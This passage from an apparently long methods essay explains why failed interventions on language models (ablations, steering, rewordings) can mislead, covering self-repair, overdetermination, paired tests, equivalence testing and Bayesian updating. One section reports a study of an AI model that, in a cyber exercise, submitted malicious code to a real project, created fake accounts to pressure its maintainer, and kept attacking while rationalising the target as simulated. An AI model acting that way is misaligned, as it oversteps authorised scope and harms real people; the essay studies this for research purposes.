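AlterRep and INLP are the most informative pair to compare because they use the same trained classifiers and differ mainly in that AlterRep replaces the property while INLP removes it. Replacing it worked far better. Canby and colleagues suggest this is because no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so removal produces activations that correspond to no real input. If so, the validation probes may also be inaccurate on those activations, and the low completeness scores may partly be a measurement problem. Either way, a researcher who removes a property and sees no effect has little reason to be confident that the removal worked.

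More complete interventions also tended to change BERT's answers more. BERT originally chose the correct verb 98.6% of the time, and AlterRep made it choose the wrong one almost every time at most strengths. Part of AlterRep's advantage over the removal methods would exist even if every method worked perfectly, because replacement should make BERT choose the wrong verb almost always, while removal should leave it guessing and still correct about half the time.

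The best method is less certain than it appears from the table. In layers 1 to 9, the nonlinear methods were more reliable than AlterRep, and in the version published in December 2025, Canby and colleagues conclude that nonlinear methods are almost always more reliable than linear ones. They report a trade-off between completeness and selectivity in both versions.

A null result can be inconclusive even when the intervention passes a manipulation check. In the tiny network from Makelov and colleagues, a researcher could change the hidden value that the output doesn't depend on, confirm the change with a probe, and still see no effect.

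An ablation can also fail because the feature it sets to zero is already zero. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network whose true properties were known, then matched each property to the SAE feature with the closest direction. In a deliberately poor SAE, ablating the matched feature had exactly zero effect for 17 of 22 properties, because none of those 17 features was active on any of 500 inputs containing its property.

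Most of the 17 were poor matches. But in a rerun that counted only close matches, 3 of 18 features in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in a well-trained one were never active when their property was present. The same was true of one in seven features that passed a looser test in a published SAE for GPT-2 Small. Researchers can easily avoid this mistake by counting how often a feature is active on the relevant prompts before ablating it.

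### Another cause is enough on its own

Even a complete and selective intervention can fail if the error is overdetermined, meaning that it has several causes that are each sufficient to produce it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would break it. The bottle would still break if one throw were removed, so someone who tested one throw at a time would conclude that neither rock broke it.

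In the related case of preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy had not thrown. Mueller argues that ablating one part of a network at a time would find the equivalent of Suzy's rock and miss the equivalent of Billy's. This seems too optimistic, because the bottle also breaks if only Suzy is stopped, so a researcher who recorded only whether it broke would miss both. Ablation finds the first cause only if the backup is weaker or if the researcher measures something more detailed than whether the final outcome occurred.

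Errors on date questions could have the same structure. Suppose the 160 wrong answers in the invented example come from two faults, confusing similarly named places and mixing up a place's founding date with other dates, and that 120 answers have both faults, 20 have only the first and 20 have only the second. Fixing either fault alone corrects 20 answers and lowers the error rate from 40% to 35%. Fixing both lowers it to zero. Testing the faults separately and adding the two effects would explain only 10 of the 40 percentage points.

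In a neural network, overdetermination can arise when two neurons feed a third whose activation has an upper limit. As a simplified case, let

b = min(1, a₁ + a₂),

with a₁ and a₂ both equal to 1. Setting either to zero leaves b at 1, and setting both to zero reduces it to 0. How often this happens is unclear. Mueller notes that redundancy is common in language models but that, as of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large one. Often the contributions simply add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect.

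The direct check is to remove several suspected causes together. The computation required grows quickly, since 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs and far more groups of three or more. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds a group one component at a time instead of trying every combination.

An easier check is to add the suspected cause where it is absent, by activating the signal on questions that the model normally answers correctly. If errors appear, the signal can cause them, even though removing it elsewhere made no difference.

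More varied prompts can also help. In another of Mueller's examples, one neuron detects words about geography, another detects words about politics, and both lead the model to predict country names. The two are nearly interchangeable on prompts about international relations, but prompts about mountains or elections would distinguish them.

### Later layers make up for the loss

In self-repair, a backup takes over only when a researcher ablates the usual mechanism. Mueller classes two known cases as preemption. One is backup heads, attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between words) that take over when the heads that normally do the job are ablated. Researchers found them in GPT-2 Small, on the task with Mary and John. The other is the Hydra effect, in which ablating one attention layer causes another to compensate.

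Self-repair matters for null results because the ablated part may have been doing real work in every ordinary run. To detect it, a researcher can run the ablation twice, once with the later layers free to respond and once with their outputs held at the values from an ordinary run. The share of the damage that the later layers repair is then

repair = 1 − (effect with later layers free) / (effect with later layers held).

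If an ablation lowers the margin of the correct answer by 2.0 when the later layers are held fixed, but by only 0.5 when they are allowed to respond, the later layers have compensated for 75% of the ablation's effect. This estimate is imperfect because holding the later layers fixed creates a combination of activations that would not normally occur.

### The wrong place, direction or strength

An intervention can target the right property but act too late in the network to affect the output. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-3-4B with SAE features related to the role the model was playing. In preliminary tests, steering at layer 29 of 34 had little effect on the text, so they used layers 9, 17 and 22.

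An intervention can also fail because it is applied to the wrong tokens. Danilov and colleagues found three features that, when steered, made the model drop an assigned role and speak as an AI assistant, even after it had replied in character. This happened only when the steering covered at least part of a later user message. A researcher who steered only the model's replies would have missed the effect. Researchers can check for this problem by repeating an intervention across layers and token positions.

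Bal gives a clear example of a wrong direction. The first version of the audit's steering code always pushed a feature in the positive direction. In one test model, however, the matched feature pointed almost opposite to the property it represented, with a weight of −0.82. The model's output passed through a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. In simplified form,

output = max(0, −0.82 × a),

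where a is the strength of the steering. Setting a to +1 gives max(0, −0.82) = 0, the same output as with no steering. Setting it to −1 gives 0.82. With the wrong sign, the measured effect was exactly 0.0.

An effect of exactly zero is suspicious, because an intervention that reaches a network's output usually changes it at least slightly. Bal caught the fault with a positive control, and steering in both directions would also have revealed it.

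Correcting the sign also showed that steering a feature can reveal an effect that ablating it misses. In the well-trained SAE, one feature served two properties that pointed in opposite directions. It was active whenever the first property was present and never when the second was. Ablating it therefore had no effect on the second property, but steering it in the negative direction raised that property's output by 310 times the average change in the others.

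An intervention can also miss a real effect because it is too weak. In the multiple-choice experiments by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, typical edits moved the margin so little that they could change only answers that were nearly tied. A stronger intervention isn't always the solution, since Canby and colleagues found that selectivity dropped past a certain strength. It is better to test a range of strengths and record the margin as well as the error rate.

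### The model responds to the intervention

Besides removing part of the process that produces an error, an intervention can switch the model to a different process. Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University found this in *Schrödinger's CoT* (2026) while testing whether a model uses its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer.

In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, added pairs of three-digit numbers in steps. For 111 + 435, its written steps include 111 + 400 = 511 and then 511 + 30 = 541. The intervention changed the number at the start of the second addition from 511 to 611. The model should then write 641 if it uses the written number, but still write 541 if it gets the sum some other way.

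Over 256 problems, the model wrote the sum that matched the edit 21.1% of the time at this step and 39.3% of the time on average across the five steps tested. These rates don't establish that the model mostly ignores its written reasoning, because an altered number contradicts the text before it and is easy to detect. When Kang and colleagues let the model continue freely after such edits and read 60 of the continuations, it had explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% of them, whereas an ordinary chain without an error would contain nothing to correct.

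Kang and colleagues then tested whether the edit changed how the model used its own text. A model's attention pattern determines how much it draws on each earlier word. They recorded the patterns from 20 other, unedited problems and imposed them on the model while it processed the edited ones.

| Attention pattern during the second addition | Sum matched the edited number |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
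| Imposed from problems without edits | 73.3% |
| Imposed from problems with edits | 14.7% |

The last row controls for the disturbance that imposing any pattern might cause. Since the figure rose only with patterns from unedited problems, the edit evidently led the model to rely less on the altered number. The original experiment therefore probably underestimated how much the model uses this number in ordinary runs. This doesn't show that the model needs the number, because it might also be able to work out the sum from the original question. The effect was weaker at most other steps.

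Kang and colleagues got similar results when they changed the activations instead of the text. The model mostly followed the altered number when they changed it in layers 5 to 19, and mostly kept the original sum when they changed it in earlier or later layers. They suggest that early layers detect the inconsistency, and that the answer is already determined by the late layers.

Unlike the self-repair described above, this response can be triggered by a small error, without ablating anything. A researcher can check for it by looking for signs in the model's text, such as "Wait", and by holding fixed whatever part of the model might be responding.

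### A hard case: the AISI replay

Several of these explanations could explain the results of an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The attack rates below measure misconduct rather than factual errors, but the reasoning about causes is the same.

In July 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

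During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. This false assumption may have caused the attack. If so, telling the model that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person should have stopped it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident without internet access. In long tasks, a summary periodically replaces the model's earlier work. They took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "personas", and added up to 16 clarifications. The clarifications stated, for example, that the maintainer was not an authorised target and that the attack would affect real people. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. The attack rate did not fall, and with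 all 16 the model continued the attack in every run.

The researchers separately asked the model direct questions about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise. With about four clarifications, the model began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but the clarifications did not change its actions. The questions serve as a manipulation check, which the intervention seems to pass.

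The answers did not stay changed, however. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, Järviniemi and colleagues also asked about the maintainer after every turn, and Mythos 5 answered more often that the maintainer was simulated as the attack went on. New evidence is unlikely to explain this. Another model, Claude Opus 5, reviewed what Mythos 5 had found and judged that the findings pointed against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, neither way in 6, and towards a link in one. The correction may therefore have worn off, in which case the intervention did not change the suspected cause for long enough to test it.

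Asking the model about harm may also have changed its answer. A direct question makes the model consider harm, which it often did not do while attacking. Across the models tested, 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5's answer may therefore not reflect what guided its actions a moment later.

Järviniemi and colleagues favour a different explanation, which they call motivated reasoning. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, such as inferring that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant. Every invalid argument they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. They suggest that training had favoured conclusions that allow the model to complete its task,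 though they acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect. On this account, the model both attacks the target and claims that it is simulated because it is pursuing the task, so correcting the claim would not stop the attack.

In a further test, Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the summary ordering the model not to attack, and it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Changing the summary could therefore affect the model's behaviour, but this is only a partial positive control because an order differs from a statement of fact. The summary also still listed ways to continue the attack among its next steps, which may have been enough to keep the model attacking regardless of how it classified the maintainer.

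The experiment measured how the model answered questions and whether it continued an attack already under way, including by preparing further steps. It did not directly measure what the model took to be true while acting. The results are strong evidence that Mythos 5 did not continue the attack merely because it lacked information about the maintainer. They are much weaker evidence that its assumption that the target was simulated did not contribute, because the model returned to that assumption more often as the attack went on.

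## How much a failed intervention should change one's mind

A researcher who changes a suspected cause, X, and finds the same error rate as before will be inclined to conclude that X doesn't cause the errors. The argument runs:

1. If X causes the errors, changing X changes the error rate.
2. The intervention changed X.
3. The error rate did not change.
4. Therefore X does not cause the errors.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but a failed intervention doesn't show whether they are. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics early in the twentieth century, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts. A hypothesis predicts a result only together with other assumptions, for example about how the instruments work. A wrong prediction therefore shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is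 false, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed".

The premise that changing X would change the error rate assumes that nothing else produces the same errors once X is gone. Redundant causes and self-repair both violate this assumption. Danilov and colleagues preferred steering to ablation partly because several features may carry the same information and a model can recover at one word what a researcher removed at another. Even if this assumption fails, the experiment still shows that the errors don't depend on X alone.

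A failed intervention provides almost no evidence about X unless it changed X, which researchers often take for granted. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code for ablating single attention heads in GPT-2 Small. The code acted after the model had mixed the outputs of all the heads, so it never removed any one head's contribution. The five heads it ranked as most important included none of the top five from a corrected version. When an intervention misses X in this way, the result shows only that one particular edit doesn't reduce errors, which may still be useful to a developer.

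No measurement can establish that the error rate did not change at all, because a test with a limited number of questions can only narrow the change down to a range. If that range is wide, the intervention could still have had a large effect.

### Whether the error rate stayed the same

In the invented example, the model gets 40% of date questions and 20% of person questions wrong. Suppose the researcher hasn't measured rarity and suspects that the date form of a question makes the model fail. The researcher takes 200 date questions and rewords them as sentences to complete, so that "In which year was the town founded?" becomes "The town was founded in the year". The rewording corrects 12 wrong answers but makes 8 right answers wrong, so the number of wrong answers falls from 80 to 76.

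The error rate has fallen by 2 percentage points, from 40% to 38%. Whether this counts against the hypothesis depends on how large a drop the hypothesis predicted. If the date form accounts for the whole gap between date and person questions, removing it should lower the error rate by 20 points. If it accounts for half the gap, the drop should be 10 points, and if it accounts for a quarter, 5 points.

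One way to calculate the uncertainty treats the two sets of answers as independent samples. The standard error of the change is then

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 200 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 200) ≈ 4.9 points,

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −11.6 to +7.6 points.

This calculation wastes information, because both sets of answers are to the same 200 questions. The model got 68 of them wrong both times and 112 right both times. Only the other 20 can show a difference between the wordings. With 12 answers fixed and 8 broken, the standard error for pairs is

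√(12 + 8 − (12 − 8)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 2.2 points,

which gives an interval from −6.4 to +2.4 points.

| Calculation | 95% interval | Drop of 20 points | Drop of 10 points | Drop of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | −11.6 to +7.6 | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Pairs | −6.4 to +2.4 | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible |

Either way, to the extent that the rewording removed the date form, that form can't explain the whole gap. By the paired calculation, the date form can't explain half of the gap either, but it could still explain a quarter.

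The usual significance test for such pairs is McNemar's test, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses to compare two ways of scoring the same sentences. In this example, the test statistic is (|12 − 8| − 1)² / (12 + 8) = 0.45, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Pairing usually helps less than it does in this example. Across 40 paired comparisons, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the paired test typically needed a little under half as many questions as the formula for independent samples. Researchers can use a paired test only if they record which answers belong to the same question. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) couldn't use one on 5,000 items because its records for the different conditions were not linked.

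### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

Researchers often report a result that isn't statistically significant as "no effect". Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of statistical practice, warn against this and recommend an equivalence test for anyone who wants to claim that an effect is negligible. The test reverses the usual starting assumption. The researcher assumes that the true change Δ is at least as large as some margin δ, and looks for enough evidence to reject this:

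H₀: |Δ| ≥ δ against H₁: |Δ| < δ

*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) fixes δ before the experiment. At the 5% level, the test succeeds exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

For the reworded questions, the paired 90% interval runs from −5.7 to +1.7 points, so the researcher can claim equivalence within 10 points but not within 5. If the rewording had no effect on average but changed one answer in ten, the researcher would need about 340 questions for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points, and about 2,100 questions for the same chance of showing it within 2 points.

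The margin of an equivalence test has to be smaller than the effect the hypothesis predicts. *The Deterministic Horizon* tested for equivalence within 5 points, but 5 points was also its threshold for the effect it wanted to exclude. The paper acknowledges that there could still be an effect at the threshold when this test is passed, and it relies more on another experiment, where the difference was only 0.9 points.

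Some studies report the smallest margin that their data support instead of choosing one. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this for a test of what language models can report about their own computation. It had more than 11,000 paired trials, so even an effect far too small to matter could be statistically significant. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also derives margins from its data, but calls them exclusion bounds, because they rule out some effects without showing that the remaining ones are negligible. It classes a result as inconclusive when the bound is wide. This seems the better way to describe such results. In the running example, the bound would be 5.7 points, and whether that is small depends on what the researcher was looking for.

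### Floors, ceilings and opposite effects

An error rate can also stay the same because the intervention can fix few of the errors. Suppose the model never learned the answers to 70 of the 80 questions it got wrong. Rewording the questions cannot fix those errors, so the error rate can fall by at most 5 points, even if the date form causes all 10 of the others. The prediction of a 20-point drop would then have been too high from the start.

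An intervention can change the probability that a model gives to the correct answer even when accuracy is near 0% or 100%, so measuring that probability sometimes helps. In Huang's experiments, GPT-2 Small answered none of 200 addition problems correctly, so no ablation could have lowered its score, and it completed 99.5% of the sequences in a copying task. On new copying examples, ablating one of the five selected heads typically cut the probability of the correct answer by about a third, compared with about 3% for a random head. But the hypothesis may have been about errors, and a shift in probability isn't a change in the error rate.

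An average can hide effects that go in opposite directions. If the 200 date questions have the same mixture as in the original example, 150 are about rare entities, with 75 errors, and 50 are about common ones, with 5 errors. Suppose all 12 fixed answers were about rare entities and all 8 broken ones were about common entities.

| | Errors before | Errors after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare entities | 75 of 150 (50%) | 63 of 150 (42%) | −8 points |
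| Common entities | 5 of 50 (10%) | 13 of 50 (26%) | +16 points |
| All | 80 of 200 (40%) | 76 of 200 (38%) | −2 points |

The rewording would have had a substantial effect on both groups. Because the researcher didn't measure rarity, the result would look like a null.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes two real cases in which an average was misleading. In one, an SAE feature seemed important for the task with Mary and John, but it was involved only when the names came in one order. In the other, steering shifted the average answer smoothly in the intended direction but moved a significant fraction of individual answers the opposite way. The note recommends reporting how much the effects vary as well as their average. It also cautions against testing many subgroups afterwards, because one is likely to show an effect by chance. Researchers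 should choose the subgroups before looking at the results.

### Calculating the change in belief

A null result should lower confidence that X causes the errors much more if the intervention probably changed X than if it probably didn't. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, can be used to calculate the difference.

Say that the researcher starts with a 0.6 probability that X causes the errors. If X is the cause and the intervention changes it, the experiment detects the effect 90% of the time. If X is not the cause, or the intervention didn't change it, the experiment shows no effect 95% of the time. Let m be the probability that the intervention changed X, and assume that m is the same whether or not X is the cause. Then

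P(no effect seen | X is the cause) = m × 0.10 + (1 − m) × 0.95

P(no effect seen | X is not the cause) = 0.95

The rewording might well have left X unchanged. A sentence to complete is no longer a question, but it still calls for a date. If the researcher sets m at 0.5 for this reason, the probability of seeing no effect when X is the cause is 0.525, and

P(X is the cause | no effect seen) = (0.6 × 0.525) / (0.6 × 0.525 + 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 0.45.

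So the researcher should move from thinking X somewhat more likely than not to be the cause to thinking it slightly less likely than not. If a manipulation check had raised m to 0.95, the probability of seeing no effect if X is the cause would be only 0.1425, and the researcher's probability that X is the cause would fall to about 0.18.

By Bayes' rule, the same null result lowers both the probability that the hypothesis is true and the probability that the intervention changed X. With m at 0.5, the second probability falls from 0.5 to about 0.32.

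Repeating the experiment is much less useful than checking whether the rewording changed X. If the researcher tries the same rewording on new questions and again sees no effect, belief in X falls only from 0.45 to 0.43, because a rewording that failed to change X the first time will fail again. If the researcher instead tries a different intervention, with an independent 0.5 chance of changing X, and sees no effect, belief falls to 0.31.

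The 90% detection rate also needs justifying. With 200 pairs and the standard error found above, the experiment would detect a drop of about 7 points 90% of the time, but a 5-point drop only about 60% of the time. If the hypothesis predicts a 5-point drop, a null result with m at 0.95 lowers belief in the hypothesis to about 0.40 rather than 0.18.

People who start with different beliefs will still disagree after seeing the same result:

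| Belief before | After, if m = 0.5 | After, if m = 0.8 | After, if m = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Someone who was 90% confident in X and doubted the intervention can reasonably remain 83% confident. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, argues that such resistance to contrary evidence can follow from sound reasoning and needn't be a sign of bias. Gershman uses a simpler formula that Strevens derived in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001). With h for the central hypothesis, a for the auxiliary assumption it depends on, and d for the failed prediction, it is

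P(h | d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h)).

Under the formula, a failed prediction proves that h and a are not both true. If h is the claim that X causes the errors and a is the claim that the intervention changed X, belief in h falls from 0.6 to 0.43 when P(a | h) is 0.5, and to 0.07 when it is 0.95. The 0.07 is well below 0.18 because the formula leaves no chance that an experiment misses a real effect.

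This does not fully solve Duhem's problem, because the researcher still has to justify the value of m. A researcher who chooses m after seeing the result can protect almost any hypothesis. The value should come from a manipulation check, or at least from an estimate recorded before the experiment.

### An informative failure

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, report a failed intervention in which they did measure the suspected cause. They gave five small language models multi-step arithmetic problems. In some versions, they replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one and carried the mistake forward without telling the model.

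Goel and colleagues used a probe on the activations to detect whether the text contained a planted mistake, with an AUROC above 0.98 for every model. But when they used the probe's score to predict which planted mistakes would lead to a wrong final answer, the AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing.

They then tested whether acting on this signal would improve the answers. In one intervention, whenever the probe detected a mistake, the model redid the previous step and the new answer replaced the old one. The probe then fired on 32–39% of problems with planted mistakes, down from 96–100%, but accuracy did not rise in proportion.

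The second set of probe readings showed that the intervention removed the signal in roughly three out of five cases, but many answers were still wrong. For most of the problems, someone who thinks the signal causes the errors therefore can't reply that the intervention left it unchanged.

Goel and colleagues state in their results that the signal is not the immediate cause of the wrong answers, but in their discussion they write only that it is "not necessarily" the cause. The experiment supports no more than the weaker claim. The intervention changed the text the model was reading, not the activations directly, so it altered other things along with the signal. The planted mistakes had also lowered accuracy by only 4 to 8 points, so a fall of about 60 points in the probe's firing rate could never have produced a gain of similar size.

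The results for one model, Qwen2.5-3B, were also too few to show whether the intervention helped. Over 65 problems, it fixed 21 answers and broke 16, a net gain of 7.7 percentage points. The paired 95% interval runs from about −11 to +26 points, so the intervention may have restored all of the accuracy lost to the planted mistakes or none of it.

The average may also combine opposite effects. When the planted mistake was a wrong unit, such as hours for minutes, accuracy rose by 37.5 points, with 7 answers fixed and 1 broken out of 16. When the mistake confused the percentage kept with the percentage removed, accuracy fell by 18.2 points, with 2 fixed and 4 broken out of 11. These differences are suggestive at best, because a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1 would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and this was the most uneven of five groups.

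The failure still helps show how many of the errors the signal could explain. When nobody had planted a mistake, the models still got 69% to 77% of the problems wrong, except for the one that used extended reasoning, which did even worse. Most of their errors must have had another cause, so a developer couldn't expect to fix them by removing whatever the probe detects.

### What becomes of the correlation

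The reworded date questions still had an error rate of 38%, almost twice the 20% for person questions. The null result on the date form is therefore no reason to dismiss the link between date questions and errors, or to stop using question type to predict errors.

What has lost support is one causal reading of the correlation, that putting the request as a question about a date makes the model fail. Several others remain:

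- The date questions are about more obscure entities, or ask for facts that appear less often in the training text.
- The answer key is stricter about dates than about names.
- The model fails because it has to produce a date, whether the prompt is a question or an unfinished sentence.
- The wording does cause errors, but another cause is enough to produce most of the same ones.
- The wording causes a small share of the errors, up to about 6 points.

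The null result is evidence for obscurity and for a strict answer key as explanations. Either would lead us to expect it, because rewording a question changes neither the fact nor the key. The suggestion that another cause makes up for the wording is merely compatible with the result, so it needs evidence of its own before anyone should prefer it.

The opposite mistake is to keep the original hypothesis by assuming that the intervention must have failed. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that a person can hold on to any belief, whatever the evidence, by giving up enough others. Larry Laudan replied that this shows only that doing so is possible, not that it is reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Laudan's reply is incomplete, because Quine thought that standards of reasonableness were also open to revision. That difficulty rarely matters for experiments on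 language models, because a researcher can check whether a prompt still calls for a date, or whether an ablated feature was active in the first place.

### When it is legitimate to rescue a hypothesis

Astronomers have defended Newton's theory against failed predictions by proposing unknown planets, with mixed results. When Uranus did not follow its predicted orbit, they calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to disturb it, and observers found Neptune in 1846. Urbain Le Verrier, who had made one of those calculations, later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity eventually explained the irregularity.

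Both proposals were legitimate when astronomers made them, because each predicted something new that could turn out to be false. The philosopher Imre Lakatos set a similar standard for a series of theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains. He called a series progressive if each revision predicts new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if the revisions predict nothing new or their predictions keep failing. A rescue is therefore worth testing if it makes a new prediction that could fail, but the hypothesis regains support only if the prediction succeeds.

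Kang and colleagues suggested that altering a number in a model's written reasoning makes the model rely on that number less. Their suggestion meets this standard. If it is right, the model should follow the altered number more often when given attention patterns from unedited problems, and it did.

It helps to write down beforehand what would count as failure. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) does this for SAE features that seem to detect ungrammatical sentences. Ablating them should make ungrammatical sentences more probable, do so more than ablating the same number of random features, and affect ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones. The hypothesis has to pass every test, so a researcher can't save it by pointing to the ones it passed. Goel and colleagues likewise preregistered the prediction that a signal lasting over several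 steps would predict failure better than its highest value, but they report that it didn't.

In the running example, the researcher could defend the hypothesis by saying that the unfinished sentences still called for a date. If so, errors should fall when a new prompt asks about the same fact without calling for a date. Suppose the researcher tries such a prompt, a manipulation check puts the chance that it changed X at 0.95, and the detection rates are the same as before. If the error rate falls, belief in the hypothesis should rise from 0.45 to about 0.93. If the error rate again stays the same, belief should fall to about 0.11.

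## Designing an intervention that matches the signal

Wording is only one of the differences between the date questions and the person questions, and it is tempting to test it first because it is easy to edit. A better approach is to start from the correlation and work towards an experiment:

1. Describe the contrast that produced the correlation.
2. List every property that differs across it.
3. Write down what each suspected cause predicts for each possible experiment.
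4. Choose the experiment on which the predictions differ most.
5. Make the change about as large as the difference that occurs naturally.
6. Add a manipulation check, a positive control and a control change, which is a change that should have no effect.
7. Run the experiment on new questions.

### Comparing the predictions

In the invented example, the researcher compared 400 date questions with 400 person questions. No question appeared in both forms, so the gap could have come from any property that varies between questions, including the wording, the kind of answer, the rarity of the entity, the subject and the strictness of the answer key.

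Suppose that regrading a sample has ruled out the answer key as the cause of the errors, and the researcher concentrates on three other possible causes: the wording of the question, the need to produce a date, and the rarity of the entity.

The table shows the error rate each candidate predicts for three experiments on new date questions with the original mixture of entities, assuming that candidate explains the whole gap between 40% and 20%.

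| Suspected cause | Reword as an unfinished sentence | Ask for a person linked to the same entity | Supply the fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 20% | 20% | 0% to 20% |
| Having to produce a date | 40% | 20% | 0% to 20% |
| Rarity of the entity | 40% | 40% | About 0% |
| What the experiment separates | Wording from dates and rarity | Rarity from wording and dates | Nothing reliably |

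Supplying the fact is the least useful of these experiments, although it would probably reduce errors the most. If the founding date is in the prompt, the model doesn't have to recall it, so errors should fall whether the date was rare in training or merely hard to retrieve.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They wrote 2,925 questions that describe a scientist and ask which of two similar scientists fits the description. When the prompt gave only the two names, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight model settings. When it also gave both scientists' profiles, error rates were at most 3.4%, and were zero in six of the eight settings.

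The profiles fixed both errors that came from missing knowledge and errors that came from failing to use it, so fixing them doesn't show that the models lacked the facts. Hu and colleagues also asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist. With little thinking time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both questions correctly in 76% of cases but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those.

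Asking for a person linked to the same entity is a much better test of rarity. For each town whose founding date the model was asked for, the researcher asks who founded it. Suppose the model gets 80 of 200 date questions wrong and 78 of the 200 matching person questions. If it misses only the date for 20 entities and only the person for 18, the 95% interval for the change in error rate runs from −7 to +5 percentage points. That rules out the 20-point fall expected from wording and date production, and even a 10-point fall.

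The errors therefore seem to depend on something that the two questions about a town share. Rarity is the most likely factor, but the questions also share a subject and a country. If the error rate had fallen to 20%, the result would also have been ambiguous, because a founder's name may appear in more documents than the founding date. The researcher would then have had to count how often each fact appeared.

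### Matching the size and adding controls

In the invented example, replacing every rare entity with a common one would lower the error rate on the affected questions by 40 points, but the gap between date and person questions is only 20 points. Rare entities appear in 75% of the date questions and 25% of the person questions, a difference of 50 percentage points. Changing the share of rare entities by that amount should shift the error rate by 0.50 × 40 = 20 points, which is the whole gap.

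As with steering, too small a change can miss a real cause and too large a one can produce unrelated errors.

For the manipulation check, an outside reader can again judge what kind of answer each question calls for. For a positive control, the researcher can ask about the same events twice, once for the year and once for the exact day. An answer that gets the exact day right also gets the year right, so the exact-day questions should have a higher error rate. If the experiment doesn't detect that difference, it can't be trusted to detect a difference between questions about dates and questions about persons.

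A suitable control is to replace "founded" with "established", which gives a paraphrase baseline. These tests should all use new questions, because the researcher may have thought of the candidates while reading errors on the old ones.

### An example from logic puzzles

Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) followed much of this procedure in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*. They gave models a puzzle with eight numbered points and a list of the connections between them. The model had to colour the points with four colours so that no two connected points matched, or state that this was impossible. In most errors, the model called a solvable puzzle impossible.

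In earlier work, Heyman and Zylberberg found more errors on puzzles that are hard to solve without backtracking, and concluded that the models were weak at searching through possibilities. But that comparison mixed puzzles with different numbers of connections, and models also make more errors on puzzles with more connections. When they compared new puzzles with exactly 19 or exactly 20 connections, two models instead made fewer errors on the puzzles that should require more backtracking.

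They then read the models' written reasoning and found that it included connections that were not in the prompt, most often between the two highest-numbered points, 6 and 7. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly called 39 puzzles in the mathematical format impossible. In 33 of those responses, the answer would have been right if the invented connections had been real.

Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an answer, so Heyman and Zylberberg designed a test that needs only the final answers. They generated 400 solvable puzzles with 20 to 23 connections, and another 400 that would become impossible if points 6 and 7 were connected. If models tend to invent that connection, they should make more errors on the second set, and almost all of them did.

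The second set may also be harder for other reasons, since a puzzle may have few solutions if adding one connection makes it impossible. A tighter control would renumber the points so that the critical connection is between 0 and 1. The underlying puzzle would stay the same, but the model would be less likely to invent that connection.

### Changing how rare a fact is in training

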